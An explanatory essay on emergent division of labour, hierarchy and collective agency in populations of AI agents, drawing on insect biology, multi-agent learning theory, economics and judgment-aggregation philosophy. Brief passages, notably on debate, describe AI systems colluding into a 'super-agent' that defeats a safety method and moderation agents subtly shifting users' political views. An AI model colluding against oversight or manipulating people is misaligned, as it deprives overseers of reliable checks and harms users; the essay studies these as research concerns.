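# Division of labour, hierarchy and collective agency in populations of AI agents

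## What it would mean for many AI agents to act as one

Collective agency is the idea that a group can behave as a single agent with its own goal. People rely on this idea when they talk about what a country wants or what strategy a company is pursuing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether it also applies to groups of AI programs, since companies run hundreds or thousands of these programs and let them interact.

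A thousand copies of one AI model could be organised in different ways to repair a thousand faults in a large piece of software. In the simplest arrangement, each copy works alone on one fault. If a single copy succeeds 70% of the time, an observer can predict about 700 repairs. In another arrangement, the copies share a written record. Some sort the faults by urgency instead of repairing them, some assign work, and a few only test the others' repairs. When one copy finds that forty of the faults have a common cause, it posts this in the record, and forty copies stop what they were doing. The model is the same in both arrangements, but to predict the outcome of the second, an observer has to know how the copies are organised.

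Can organisation of this kind arise without anyone designing it, and if it does, is the group usefully described as one agent? Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. Both became practical in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves on a message board.

### Agents, instances and how they affect each other

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to circumstances. A large language model on its own is not much of an agent, because it produces text in response to text and then stops. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, decides what to do and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The result becomes part of what the model reads next, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

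An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text it has to work from). A thousand instances of one model have the same skills and dispositions, and differ only in their tasks and contexts. A building firm, by contrast, divides its work partly because its electricians and plumbers trained for different trades. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, traces the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialising. The report leaves open how much a group of instances that differ only in their prompts and contexts can gain from the kind of diversity that human specialists have.

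Instances can affect each other through several channels. The simplest is a message that one writes and another reads. An instance can also leave information in a shared file or memory, where others can read it later, including instances the writer doesn't know about. Agents can even coordinate without exchanging words. For example, one instance may change a piece of software, and another may find it changed and act differently. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment, and the usual example is ants following a scent trail. Agents can also affect each other through markets. In the agent economies that Genewein and colleagues describe, each agent responds to its own local incentives, and prices and auctions coordinate them.

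Human organisations often need many layers of management because people can exchange so little information in a day. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for deep hierarchies. A group of AI agents with a flat structure may therefore be highly organised, and an observer who looks only for something like a company's chain of command could miss that organisation.

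### Roles that arise and roles that someone wrote

Division of labour means that different members of a group do different parts of the work at the same time. Specialisation is a member's lasting tendency to do one kind of work more than others. A group can divide labour without specialisation, as when ten instances each take whatever job is at the top of a list. Hierarchy is an ordering in which some members assign, approve or stop the work of others.

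Any of these is emergent if it arises from the members' interaction and nobody wrote it into the design or the instructions. Much of the organisation in present AI systems doesn't meet this condition. A developer tells one instance that it is the planner, another that it is the programmer and another that it is the reviewer, or builds in an orchestrator, an agent designed or trained to split a task and hand the parts to other agents. A tidy hierarchy in such a group is evidence of the developer's plan. Genewein and colleagues call specialisation in today's AI groups "often superficial", because the specialists are generalist models that have been given particular prompts or have divided the work among themselves.

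Many real cases fall between the designed and the emergent. A developer may give the agents a message board and tell them to coordinate, without saying who should lead. An instance may then appoint a manager because much of the human writing the model learned from describes teams with managers. The developer did not assign the role, but it owes less to the agents' interaction than a role they worked out through trial and friction. In such cases, it helps to ask how much of the structure the design, the instructions and the training already supplied.

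Emergent behaviour must also be something that a complex entity exhibits and none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. This definition comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI agents interact, which distinguishes emergent behaviours from "mere accumulations". By this definition, the 700 solitary repairs are only an accumulation.

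### Three claims, and what would count for each

Accounts of AI agents that "organise themselves" tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the members take on different roles, that the group can do what no member could, and that the group has a goal that differs from its members' goals.

The best evidence for differentiated roles would come from instances that begin with the same instructions and access. Some would come to do mostly one kind of work, and keep doing it, because of what the others are doing. An experimenter can test whether the others are the cause by running the same instances in isolation, where the roles should disappear, or by removing an instance that holds a role and seeing whether another takes it up.

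A tally of who did what is weak evidence of division of labour on its own, because chance produces apparent specialists. Suppose each of a thousand instances does ten jobs, choosing each time between writing code and testing it at random with equal probability. About 109 of them will do at least eight jobs of the same kind, and about two will do the same kind all ten times. To rule out chance, we can check whether an instance's first ten jobs predict its next ten. Differences in circumstance can also mislead. An instance whose context happens to contain a page of failed tests will probably start testing, even if there are no other agents.

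Testing the claim about capability requires comparing the group with its members working alone. Hammond and colleagues' model case is a termite colony, which proficiently builds mounds that a single termite may be incapable of building. Their AI example is a chain of narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that carries out syntheses. Together, these could design new compounds through repeated trials, which is far beyond the scope of any one of them. An engineer may well have planned every link in that chain, but the new capability would still be real. A group can therefore pass the test for capability even if a designer assigned all of its roles.

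An apparent group capability is most often the result of many attempts. If one instance solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a thousand instances that never communicate will almost certainly produce at least one solution, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A fair test therefore compares the organised group with the same number of independent attempts, given the same computing budget and some way of picking the best answer. It should also give a single agent the group's tools, because if a shared record helps only by making up for an instance's short memory, one agent with a notebook might do as well. These controls matter in practice, since Genewein and colleagues judge that the efficiency gains of today's AI groups often come from parallel work rather than specialisation.

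Goals are the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe a goal directly. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By that rule, it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite aims to build a mound, but reasonable to say so of the colony, because that goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. They also imagine moderation programs on a large social network, each with the task of increasing engagement or filtering out unwanted content. Together, the programs subtly and systematically shift users' political views, although nobody gave them a political aim.

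A steady effect need not be a goal, just as rivers carry soil to the sea without aiming to. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to change the circumstances so that the supposed group goal and the members' own goals would lead to different behaviour. In the moderation example, suppose the network changed its rules so that political content no longer raised engagement. If the programs' political influence then faded, it was a by-product of pursuing engagement. If they found a new way to push opinion in the same direction as before, even though this reduced engagement, the case for a group goal would be much stronger.

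Groups of identical instances can also be mistaken for a collective agent. If a thousand copies of one model read the same bad news, they may all sell the same shares within a second. Each copy has reacted separately, with the same disposition, to the same signal, though from outside this looks like a joint decision. Hammond and colleagues warn that such synchronised reactions could become much stronger if a handful of models underlie a vast number of seemingly diverse agents. Cutting the links between the copies would show whether they were acting jointly, because identical agents that are only reacting alike will continue to do so. An observer might still predict the thousand copies quite well by treating them as one seller, but the goal in that prediction would be the goal each copy already had. The same is true of a planned workflow in which a developer gives every member the same objective.

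A collective agent, or super-agent, is a group whose joint behaviour can be predicted well by treating the group as one agent with its own goal. This behavioural definition follows *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which states it mathematically. Many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions among the members. The behavioural definition requires neither a leader nor common aims. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish evading a predator, which may have no leader, and a market, whose buyers and sellers want different things. They also distinguish collective agency from collective intelligence, which concerns how well a group solves problems. Finding a hierarchy or an unusual skill in a population of AI agents therefore does not settle whether the population is a collective agent.

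### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a group might be a single organism is much older than computing. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture written for the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole in 1910, the American zoologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism, not just analogous to one. It behaves as a unit, resists fusion with other colonies and builds a single nest to a definite but flexible plan. It also has a division of labour, in which workers feed the colony and build, and in some species soldiers defend it.

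His most telling evidence concerned repair. If an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough reserves will rear new ones. If the experimenter removes the queen instead, a worker will often develop ovaries and lay eggs, though she cannot fully replace the queen because she has not mated. Repair can also fail. When the larvae of a certain beetle eat a colony's young, the ants try to turn their surviving queen larvae into workers, but they start too late in development and produce useless creatures halfway between the two. A regular response to a colony-wide shortage, even one that fails, is the sort of behaviour that leads people to use a group-level description.

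Wheeler then asked what regulates this cooperation, given that a colony has "neither guide, overseer nor ruler". He dismissed answers that named a hidden controller, such as the "spirit of the hive" of the Belgian author Maurice Maeterlinck. He wanted biologists to study how the parts influence one another, and thought colonies were well suited to this because their members move separately and are easy to observe. Populations of AI agents share that advantage, at least when someone logs their activity.

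Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, treated a single mind as a group. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Minsky (1977) presented a theory he was developing with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organised society of communicating "agents". He worked it out at length in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky's agents are much simpler than language model agents. Each does some small thing that needs no thought, and he wanted to explain how intelligence could come from parts that have none. Language model agents are already capable individually, so the question for them is whether anything further appears at the level of the group.

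By the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI often assumed that many AI agents would act as one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputed the assumption that a system of rational AI agents can, or even must, be regarded as one agent. He expected very capable AI to take the form of many services, such as translation, design or prediction, each with a bounded task. He argued that rational agents have no canonical way to combine their preferences into one set, and that game theory shows they can interact in ways that leave them all worse off. Some services would compete, and others would have the job of criticising each other's proposals. An outsider can also consult one service and then its rival, which is impossible if the two are a single entity.

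These arguments refute the claim that AI services must act as one, but they are weaker against the possibility that some groups of services will. A company's sales and legal departments can give a caller different answers, and people still find it useful to speak of what the company wants. Drexler also observed that a fixed function, which maps each input to an output and never adapts, cannot collude with anything. This does not apply to language model agents that read each other's notes and change their plans. Drexler saw no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. He allowed that coupled AI services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for research into how to avoid it.

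Hammond and colleagues took up that concern in February 2025 and divided it into dangerous capabilities and dangerous goals that might emerge in a group. They noted that advanced AI agents can share information, replicate and update their behaviour more easily than animals can, which might make it easier for higher-level agency to emerge. They also called the subject speculative. They knew of simple termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination, but they knew of no examples of collective agency among agents built on large language models.

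Safety researchers fear that several simpler AI systems could inadvertently form an agent whose abilities and goals are distinct from those of any member. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a "super-agent". One of their examples is a safety method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that each exposes the other's errors. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents. If the pair came to behave as one agent with some aim other than the truth, the protection could fail, and testing either debater alone might not reveal the problem.

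## Models of how similar units come to divide labour

Wheeler's question about what regulates work in an ant colony without an overseer now has a partial answer in two short equations. The answer is relevant to AI because the workers need not differ at the start. Ants that begin identical can become specialists, and in principle so can copies of one model. Whether specialization helps the group depends on the kind of work and on what counts as success.

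### Response thresholds

Suppose that a colony's larvae give off a hunger signal, which grows stronger the longer nobody feeds them. Biologists call such a signal the stimulus for a task. Each worker also has a threshold for each task, which is the strength of stimulus at which it is as likely to start work as not. If s is the stimulus and t is the worker's threshold, the probability that the worker starts is

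s² / (s² + t²)

A worker with a threshold of 10 responds to stimuli of 5, 10 and 30 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A less sensitive nestmate with a threshold of 30 responds to the same stimuli with probabilities of about 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5.

The other equation describes the stimulus, which rises at a steady rate and falls in proportion to the share of the colony's time spent on the task. Each larva that the sensitive worker feeds weakens the stimulus, so it is seldom strong enough to make the nestmate act. If the sensitive worker dies, the larvae get hungrier, the stimulus rises towards 30 and the nestmate takes over. The two ants never exchange messages. Each responds only to the state of the larvae, which the other has changed, so this is a form of stigmergy.

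Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) showed that a fixed-threshold model can account for observations of ants that the biologist E. O. Wilson published in 1984. A later paper, *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, compares the model with insect colonies that mix workers of different genotypes, ages or body types, and concludes that thresholds alone do not explain how these colonies divide labour. The model also does not explain how workers come to differ, which is the most important question for identical agents, because the modeller has to put those differences in by hand.

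### How identical workers become specialists

Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (*Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, 1998) removed that assumption by letting thresholds change with experience. A worker's threshold for a task falls while the worker does the task and rises otherwise. In their main simulation the threshold falls ten times as fast as it rises, so a worker that spends more than one eleventh of its time on a task becomes steadily more sensitive to it.

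The simulation started with five workers and two tasks. Every threshold was initially 500, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and every worker spent a tenth of its time on each task. The workers differed only through small random disturbances, which represent the slightly different conditions each ant meets. If one worker happens to do a little more of task 2 early on, its threshold for that task falls, so it responds sooner the next time. Its work also keeps the stimulus low, so the others do less of task 2, their thresholds for it rise, and the initial difference becomes lasting.

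In the simulation, two workers ended up spending about 80% of their time on task 2 and 5% on task 1. The other three spent about 55% on task 1 and 5% on task 2. The specialists in task 1 each work less, but there are more of them, and both tasks get the same total, about 1.75 workers' worth of time.

Specialisation depends on the speed of forgetting. In runs with 100 workers, no specialists appeared when forgetting was fast, and every worker counted as a specialist when forgetting was very slow. A real split between workers appeared only at intermediate speeds.

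The model also makes a testable prediction. Theraulaz and colleagues simulated removing all 50 specialists in task 1 from a colony of 100. Once the absence exceeded 1,700 time steps, the remaining workers began to take over the task. Once it exceeded 3,700, they tended to keep doing it even after the original specialists came back. If thresholds were fixed, the original division of labour would return when the specialists did. An experimenter could run the same test on AI agents, removing those that hold a role and restoring them later, to find out whether their roles had developed through experience.

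In threshold models, the modeller lists the tasks in advance, and *Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation (2025)* objects that differentiation into predefined roles still comes partly from outside. These models also have no mechanism for creating a new task. A language model agent can create one, for instance by deciding that someone should keep a list of duplicate fault reports.

A running instance usually can't learn as Theraulaz's ants do, because its weights stay fixed while it works, but its context and notes do change. An instance that has just diagnosed ten database errors has the relevant files in its context, so it is the obvious choice for the eleventh. *Cognitive Cells (2026)* proposes an experiment to test the hypothesis that differences in memory alone could produce a stable division of labour among agents with identical weights. It predicts that roles will appear fairly suddenly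 above some critical combination of group size and pressure of work.

### When specialising pays

In the threshold model of Theraulaz and colleagues, workers settle into stable roles even though all have the same fixed efficiency, so specialists are no better at their jobs than other workers. Finding stable roles in a group of AI agents is therefore no evidence that the group benefits from them.

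Any gain from dividing labour depends largely on how output grows with effort. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and effort e on a task produces e raised to a power a. With a = 2, doubling the effort quadruples the output. Two generalists, who each split their effort equally, together produce 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 per task, while two specialists, who each work on a different task, produce 1 per task. With a = 0.5, the generalists produce about 1.41 per task and the specialists still produce 1. With a = 1, both arrangements produce the same amount.

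Returns accelerate, as with a = 2, when starting a task takes a lot of work or when two tasks interfere with each other. If an AI agent has to read a large body of code before its first repair, it makes sense for that agent to do the next repair there too. Some cyanobacteria both photosynthesise and fix nitrogen, but the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzymes that fix nitrogen, so they benefit from having different cells do the two jobs. Returns diminish when the easy gains come first. If the first hour of proofreading catches most of the errors in a document, two agents may catch more by each spending an hour on each of two documents than by each spending two hours on a different one.

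In *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) found that division of labour within a species can evolve without accelerating returns, which biologists had long thought necessary. They built on a result that Yanni and colleagues had published the year before. They modelled groups of genetically identical cells, in which helpers keep the group alive and reproductive cells produce offspring.

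Division of labour can also evolve without accelerating returns if cells differ in their circumstances. In a branching group, some cells have three neighbours and others have two. Those with three receive more help, so they would lose more by reproducing less, and selection favours the cells with two neighbours as helpers. Division of labour can also evolve through reciprocal specialisation, in which the extra help goes mostly to the cells that can turn it into offspring. In a filament where helpers and reproductive cells alternate, and output is proportional to effort, this works if a helper gives its neighbours more than half of what it makes. In a well-mixed group of ten cells, it would have to give away more than 90%.

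In every case, specialisation has to make the group more efficient. Without accelerating returns, the cells also need a way to settle which does what. When Cooper and colleagues let cells take roles at random, division of labour evolved only with accelerating returns, regardless of the group's structure.

In the two-agent example, suppose the group needs both tasks, so its result is the product of the two outputs. With a = 1, two generalists score 1. Two specialists who each choose a task by coin toss score 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one, for an average of 0.5. With accelerating returns (a = 2), the specialists still average 0.5 but the generalists score only 0.25, so specialising is better on average even though the agents sometimes choose the same task.

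Copies of one model may divide labour less well than agents that choose tasks at random, because the copies tend to make the same choice. *Beyond Division of Labor (2026)* deleted the role instructions from teams of agents working on mathematics problems. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 84.6%, although the new prompt also asked each agent for its current best answer. The remedy can be as simple as a shared list on which agents mark the jobs they have taken.

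### The shape of a team's reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together by trial and error, and an engineer writes the formula that sets the reward for the team's efforts. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which formulas make it worthwhile for agents to behave differently from one another.

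The reward formula has two rules. An inner rule turns all the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer rule turns the task scores into one reward for the team. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward a team can get when each agent may choose how to divide its effort, minus the best it can get when all agents must divide their effort in the same way.

The gain depends on how each rule treats inequality. For a given total, a Schur-convex rule gives a higher value when the amounts are more unequal, and a Schur-concave rule when they are more equal. Amir and colleagues proved that a Schur-concave inner rule leaves no gain from diversity. A strictly Schur-convex inner rule produces a gain if the reward rises with every task score and the best uniform plan does not put everyone on a single task. The outer rule has the opposite effect, so a strictly Schur-convex one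 eliminates the gain, at least where the task scores always add up to the same total. The two-agent example fits the theorems, because summing squares is Schur-convex and summing square roots is Schur-concave.

The simplest rules take the lowest, average or highest value. The table applies some of them to four agents and four tasks, where each agent can split one unit of effort as it likes.

| Score for one task | Reward for the team | Best uniform team | Best diverse team | Gain |
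|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort | Lowest task score | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Highest effort | Average task score | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Highest effort | Highest task score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average effort | Lowest task score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lowest effort | Lowest task score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The top row describes a job in which each task needs one committed agent and every task must be done, such as searching four buildings. In the bottom row, the least committed agent on each task sets that task's score, so the team does worse if agents specialise. Two of the gains change if each agent must choose a single task. A uniform team then leaves three tasks untouched, so it scores 0 wherever the reward is the lowest task score. The gain rises to 1 in the top row and to 0.25 in the fourth, but stays at 0 in the bottom row because a diverse team also scores 0 there.

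Amir and colleagues trained four agents on these games for 12 million steps, and the gains matched the formulas. In a simulation where agents moved towards goals, the gain was positive only for the combinations in the top two rows, as the theory predicts. They also wrote an algorithm that adjusts the reward formula to make diversity as valuable as possible. The algorithm converged on a Schur-convex inner rule and a Schur-concave outer one.

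One of their experiments, which is directly relevant to copies of a model, compared teams whose agents each had a separate neural network with teams whose agents all shared one. Teams with separate networks did better when agents could see little. When agents with a shared network could sense each other, they learned to behave differently from one another, and the advantage disappeared. Agents with identical weights can therefore specialise, as long as each has something different to respond to.

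These results support only limited conclusions about language model agents. The theorems concern what a team could gain from diversity, and agents in training don't always find the best plan. Ready-made language model agents may also receive no team reward while they work, in which case only their instructions, reasoning and earlier training push them towards the better arrangement.

### Why hard problems travel upward

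In the models described so far, no unit is in charge of the others. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) attributes the layers in a firm to the cost of knowledge. Workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the exceptional ones up to specialists.

Suppose that ten workers each meet ten problems a day, and that nine problems in ten are routine. Learning to solve the routine problems takes a week, and learning to solve the rest takes another ten weeks. If everyone learns everything, the firm spends 110 weeks on training. If the workers learn only the routine problems and one additional person, the solver, learns everything, it spends 21. But the workers must then explain ten problems a day to the solver. If each explanation takes half an hour, one solver is enough. If each takes two hours, the firm needs three solvers, and total training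 time rises to 43 weeks.

A firm could instead send each problem straight to the right specialist, but it would have to know who that is. Garicano's hierarchy makes sense when it is hard to match problems with people. A worker's failed attempt then helps sort the problems, since it shows that a problem is not routine. If every problem arrived with an accurate label, specialists could work without a hierarchy.

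In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) surveyed later research and found that the early empirical studies supported many of the theory's main implications. But the theory covers only part of what people mean by hierarchy, because Garicano's solver answers questions, which is different from having the power to assign or stop work.

Dividing labour among copies of one model does not reduce training, because every copy already knows whatever the model learned. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy (2023)* extends this kind of theory to AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. In its model, firms can use these agents as workers under a human solver, as solvers above human workers or as independent producers. None of these arrangements has AI agents solving problems for other AI agents, because a copy that asks an equally knowledgeable copy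 for help gets a second attempt but no new expertise.

Groups that mix different models have more to gain from dividing labour. *The Turing Valley (2024)* describes hierarchies in which people and AI know different things and can together solve problems that neither could solve alone. The same equations can describe two kinds of AI.

Copies of one model can still differ in what they have read. If one instance has spent an hour on the logs of a failing server, asking it takes the others less work than reading the logs themselves. This is Garicano's calculation with reading in place of training. One well-informed instance could serve many others, which fits the suggestion by Genewein and colleagues that AI groups need deep hierarchies less.

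### From a group to an individual

In some cases, cooperation evolved so far that the group became an individual, as when single cells gave rise to animals and plants. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for such a transition. The members must be mutually dependent, meaning that they could once reproduce alone but now can do so only as part of the group. There must also be so little conflict among them that biologists can treat the group as one organism maximising its own reproductive success.

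Division of labour is common on the way to such a transition, but it isn't enough. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions, because their colonies have little internal conflict and their members depend on one another. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but their queens can breed without helpers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but 5–14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. Humans divide labour more elaborately than any of these species, but West and colleagues judge that humans meet neither condition.

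Whether a group is free of conflict depends heavily on how it forms. If a helper is as closely related to the young it helps to raise as it would be to its own, evolution favours helping or breeding according to which produces more young, and helpers have nothing to fight over. Clones meet this condition perfectly. Obligate multicellular life, in which cells can't go back to living alone, has arisen only where daughter cells stayed together after division. Slime moulds form when separate cells gather from their surroundings, and those cells can still live alone. West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit from cooperation can't make up for lower relatedness.

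In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) disputes that conflict was so rare. Bourke accepts that there was none at the origin of multicellular life, but argues that the first insect societies faced serious conflicts, notably over who would replace the founding queen, and that conflict remained a threat after each transition.

The reason that clones cooperate does not apply to copies of one model, even though the copies share every weight. Two cells in one body have a common interest because both pass on their genes through the same offspring. An instance of a model has no offspring, and its aims come from its training and instructions. If a developer tells one copy to sell at the highest price and another to buy at the lowest, the two have opposed aims despite their identical weights.

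Copies also fail the test of mutual dependence. *Autogenic transitions in individuality (2026)* describes the parts of a new individual as sharing "a reproductive fate". If a group of instances fails completely, the weights remain available, and the developer can start another thousand copies from them. The developer can also move one instance from the group to a job elsewhere. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, natural selection in a completed transition acts on the whole and no longer on its parts separately. Groups of instances ordinarily have no line of descent on which selection could act.

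Training the copies as a team would make the analogy closer. If a developer keeps the weight changes that raise the team's reward, the group's performance determines which behaviour survives, much as a colony's success does. Such training might make a copy useless outside its team. AI systems that copied themselves and passed on variations would make the analogy closer still. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reported in April 2026 that its researchers and their colleagues think such systems may soon emerge. This is disputed. A reply by Maarten Boudry, cited in the prior probability blog post *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat" in its title.

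A group could fail all of these biological tests and still behave as one agent. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026), which discusses humans paired with AI, distinguishes an evolutionary individual from a cognitive one, whose parts jointly maintain and revise information about the world. Many biological collectives are individuals only in the evolutionary sense, and a composite system can become more integrated in its thinking without becoming a unit of selection. Instances have no offspring, which is a good reason not to call a group of them an organism, but an observer might still be able to predict the group's behaviour by attributing a single goal to it.

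## Philosophical conditions for treating a group as an agent

Philosophers have long argued about whether companies, courts and states have goals of their own, and most of what they say applies equally to groups of AI agents. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is one of the most influential accounts. Using a robot as their motivating example, List and Pettit first ask what any agent needs, whatever it is made of, and then whether a group can have it.

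### What a group needs to be an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency. An agent must have beliefs about the world (representational states), have goals or desires (motivational states), and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. A company could meet these conditions if its accounts and market reports represent its position, an agreed plan sets its targets, and its staff act on both.

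A group's beliefs and goals must also be reasonably coherent, or the members have no single view to act on. This gets harder as decisions accumulate. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions limit its options, and it may have to revise one of them. AI agents with a shared record face the same difficulty, and the instances that made the earlier decisions may no longer be running.

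List argues that if we can't explain an entity's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one, just as physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is a reason to believe in those fields. He points to economists, who model firms as maximising profit, and to scholars of international relations, who model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two strategic players. If firms are agents, "Microsoft wants higher profits" isn't just shorthand for what its managers want. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street don't meet this test, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. The members of a group agent can disagree bitterly, as long as the group-level explanation is still needed.

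### Three agents and an inconsistent vote

Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether to release a software patch. They agree that they should release it if and only if it fixes the fault (p) and breaks nothing else (q). They have read different test results, and they vote as follows.

| | p: it fixes the fault | q: it breaks nothing else | p and q: release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
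| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each agent's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other. By two votes to one, the group holds that the repair fixes the fault, that it breaks nothing else, and that it does not do both. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a version of it in courts with several judges, where a defendant could be liable if the judges voted on each legal issue separately, but not if they voted directly on the verdict.

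The problem can also arise with connectives other than "and". List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that majority voting can produce an inconsistent view whenever the questions involve three or more propositions that can't all be true, but dropping any one of them would let the rest all be true. In the software example, these are p, q and "not both p and q". A group that votes only on unconnected yes-or-no questions doesn't have this problem.

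### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that turn the members' views into a group view and meet three conditions. Universal domain requires a rule to work for every combination of rational individual views. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which view. Systematicity requires it to treat all propositions alike, so that if the same members support two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

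They call a set of judgments complete if it settles every question, consistent if it never includes both a proposition and its negation, and deductively closed if it includes whatever follows logically from the rest. They prove that, for any group of two or more people who have to judge p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q", no rule that meets the three conditions can guarantee a group view that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

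The proof for the three software agents starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters can decide whether the group accepts a proposition. The propositions p, q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because completeness forces it to accept "not p", "not q" and "both p and q".

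A group therefore has to give something up to be sure of a coherent view. It could give up completeness by accepting a proposition only if a very large majority supports it. With k connected questions, the group avoids contradiction if it requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For the three questions about the repair, that is more than two-thirds, so three agents would have to be unanimous. They would then have no view on whether the repair fixes the fault, whether it breaks anything else or whether to release it. With ten connected questions, the threshold would be more than 90%.

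The group could also drop anonymity and let one member decide. List and Pettit observe that company directors often have such authority. In a group of AI agents, an orchestrator could have it. The group would then be as coherent as the orchestrator, but its view would be the orchestrator's.

The dilemma can't arise if the members' views are similar enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Majority voting then always gives a consistent result, which is the view of the member in the middle. Copies of one model that read the same text and reach the same conclusions meet this condition trivially, so voting gives them a coherent group view that each copy already held.

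### Deciding by premises

The remaining option is to drop systematicity and treat some questions as more basic than others. The agents could vote only on the premises, p and q, and deduce the rest. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the group releases the repair, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

A group can even decide to do something that every member opposes. List and Pettit describe three employees who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. All three think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts the danger, another doubts the measure, and the third thinks the loss is unbearable, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so if the company decides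 by voting on the premises separately, the employees give up the pay rise.

This is the main argument that a group's attitudes are not a simple sum of its members' attitudes. List accepts that the members' attitudes on all the questions, taken together, may fix what the group thinks. But the group's view on one question is not generally a function of the members' views on that same question. In the software example, suppose C now agrees with B that the repair fixes the fault but breaks something else. A still supports release, and B and C still oppose it. Yet the group's decision changes, because q now fails by two votes to one. The agents' views on release are therefore not enough to predict the group's decision.

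The result depends on which questions the group treats as premises, and logic alone doesn't settle that. If the software agents instead kept their vote against release and gave up p or q, the same three sets of opinions would lead to the opposite decision. If a developer chose the procedure, the group may hold a view that few of its members share, but that view comes largely from the design. To show that a group attitude is emergent, an investigator would need to find that the agents had worked out for themselves how to reconcile their judgments.

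A group needs more than a procedure for forming judgments to be an agent. In List's review, "accepting" a proposition could also mean wanting it to be true, so the same mathematics can apply to goals. But a short script could count the members' votes and draw the conclusion. The group is an agent only if its members, including those who voted against the result, also act on it.

### Shared intentions, joint commitments and prediction

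Other philosophers start with what the members have in mind. Michael Bratman explains shared agency through the plans of individuals. If two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, and each fits their plans to the other's, so one doesn't buy green paint after the other has started in blue. Fourie (2026) notes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Bratman does this without supposing that the pair has a mind of its own. Margaret Gilbert holds that shared agency requires a joint commitment. Two people who agree to go for a walk together become what Gilbert calls a plural subject. Neither is free to call off the walk alone, and if one wanders away without a word, the other has grounds for complaint.

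These accounts require members to have intentions or commitments that involve one another. List and Pettit's account is less demanding in this respect, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that it allows a group to be an agent even if its members share no beliefs or desires. But a shared intention doesn't require the lasting organisation that List and Pettit have in mind, so joint action alone doesn't create a group agent, although group agents often rely on it. For example, workers who go on strike, or villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, may share an intention and achieve something together, but List still regards the individuals as the agents.

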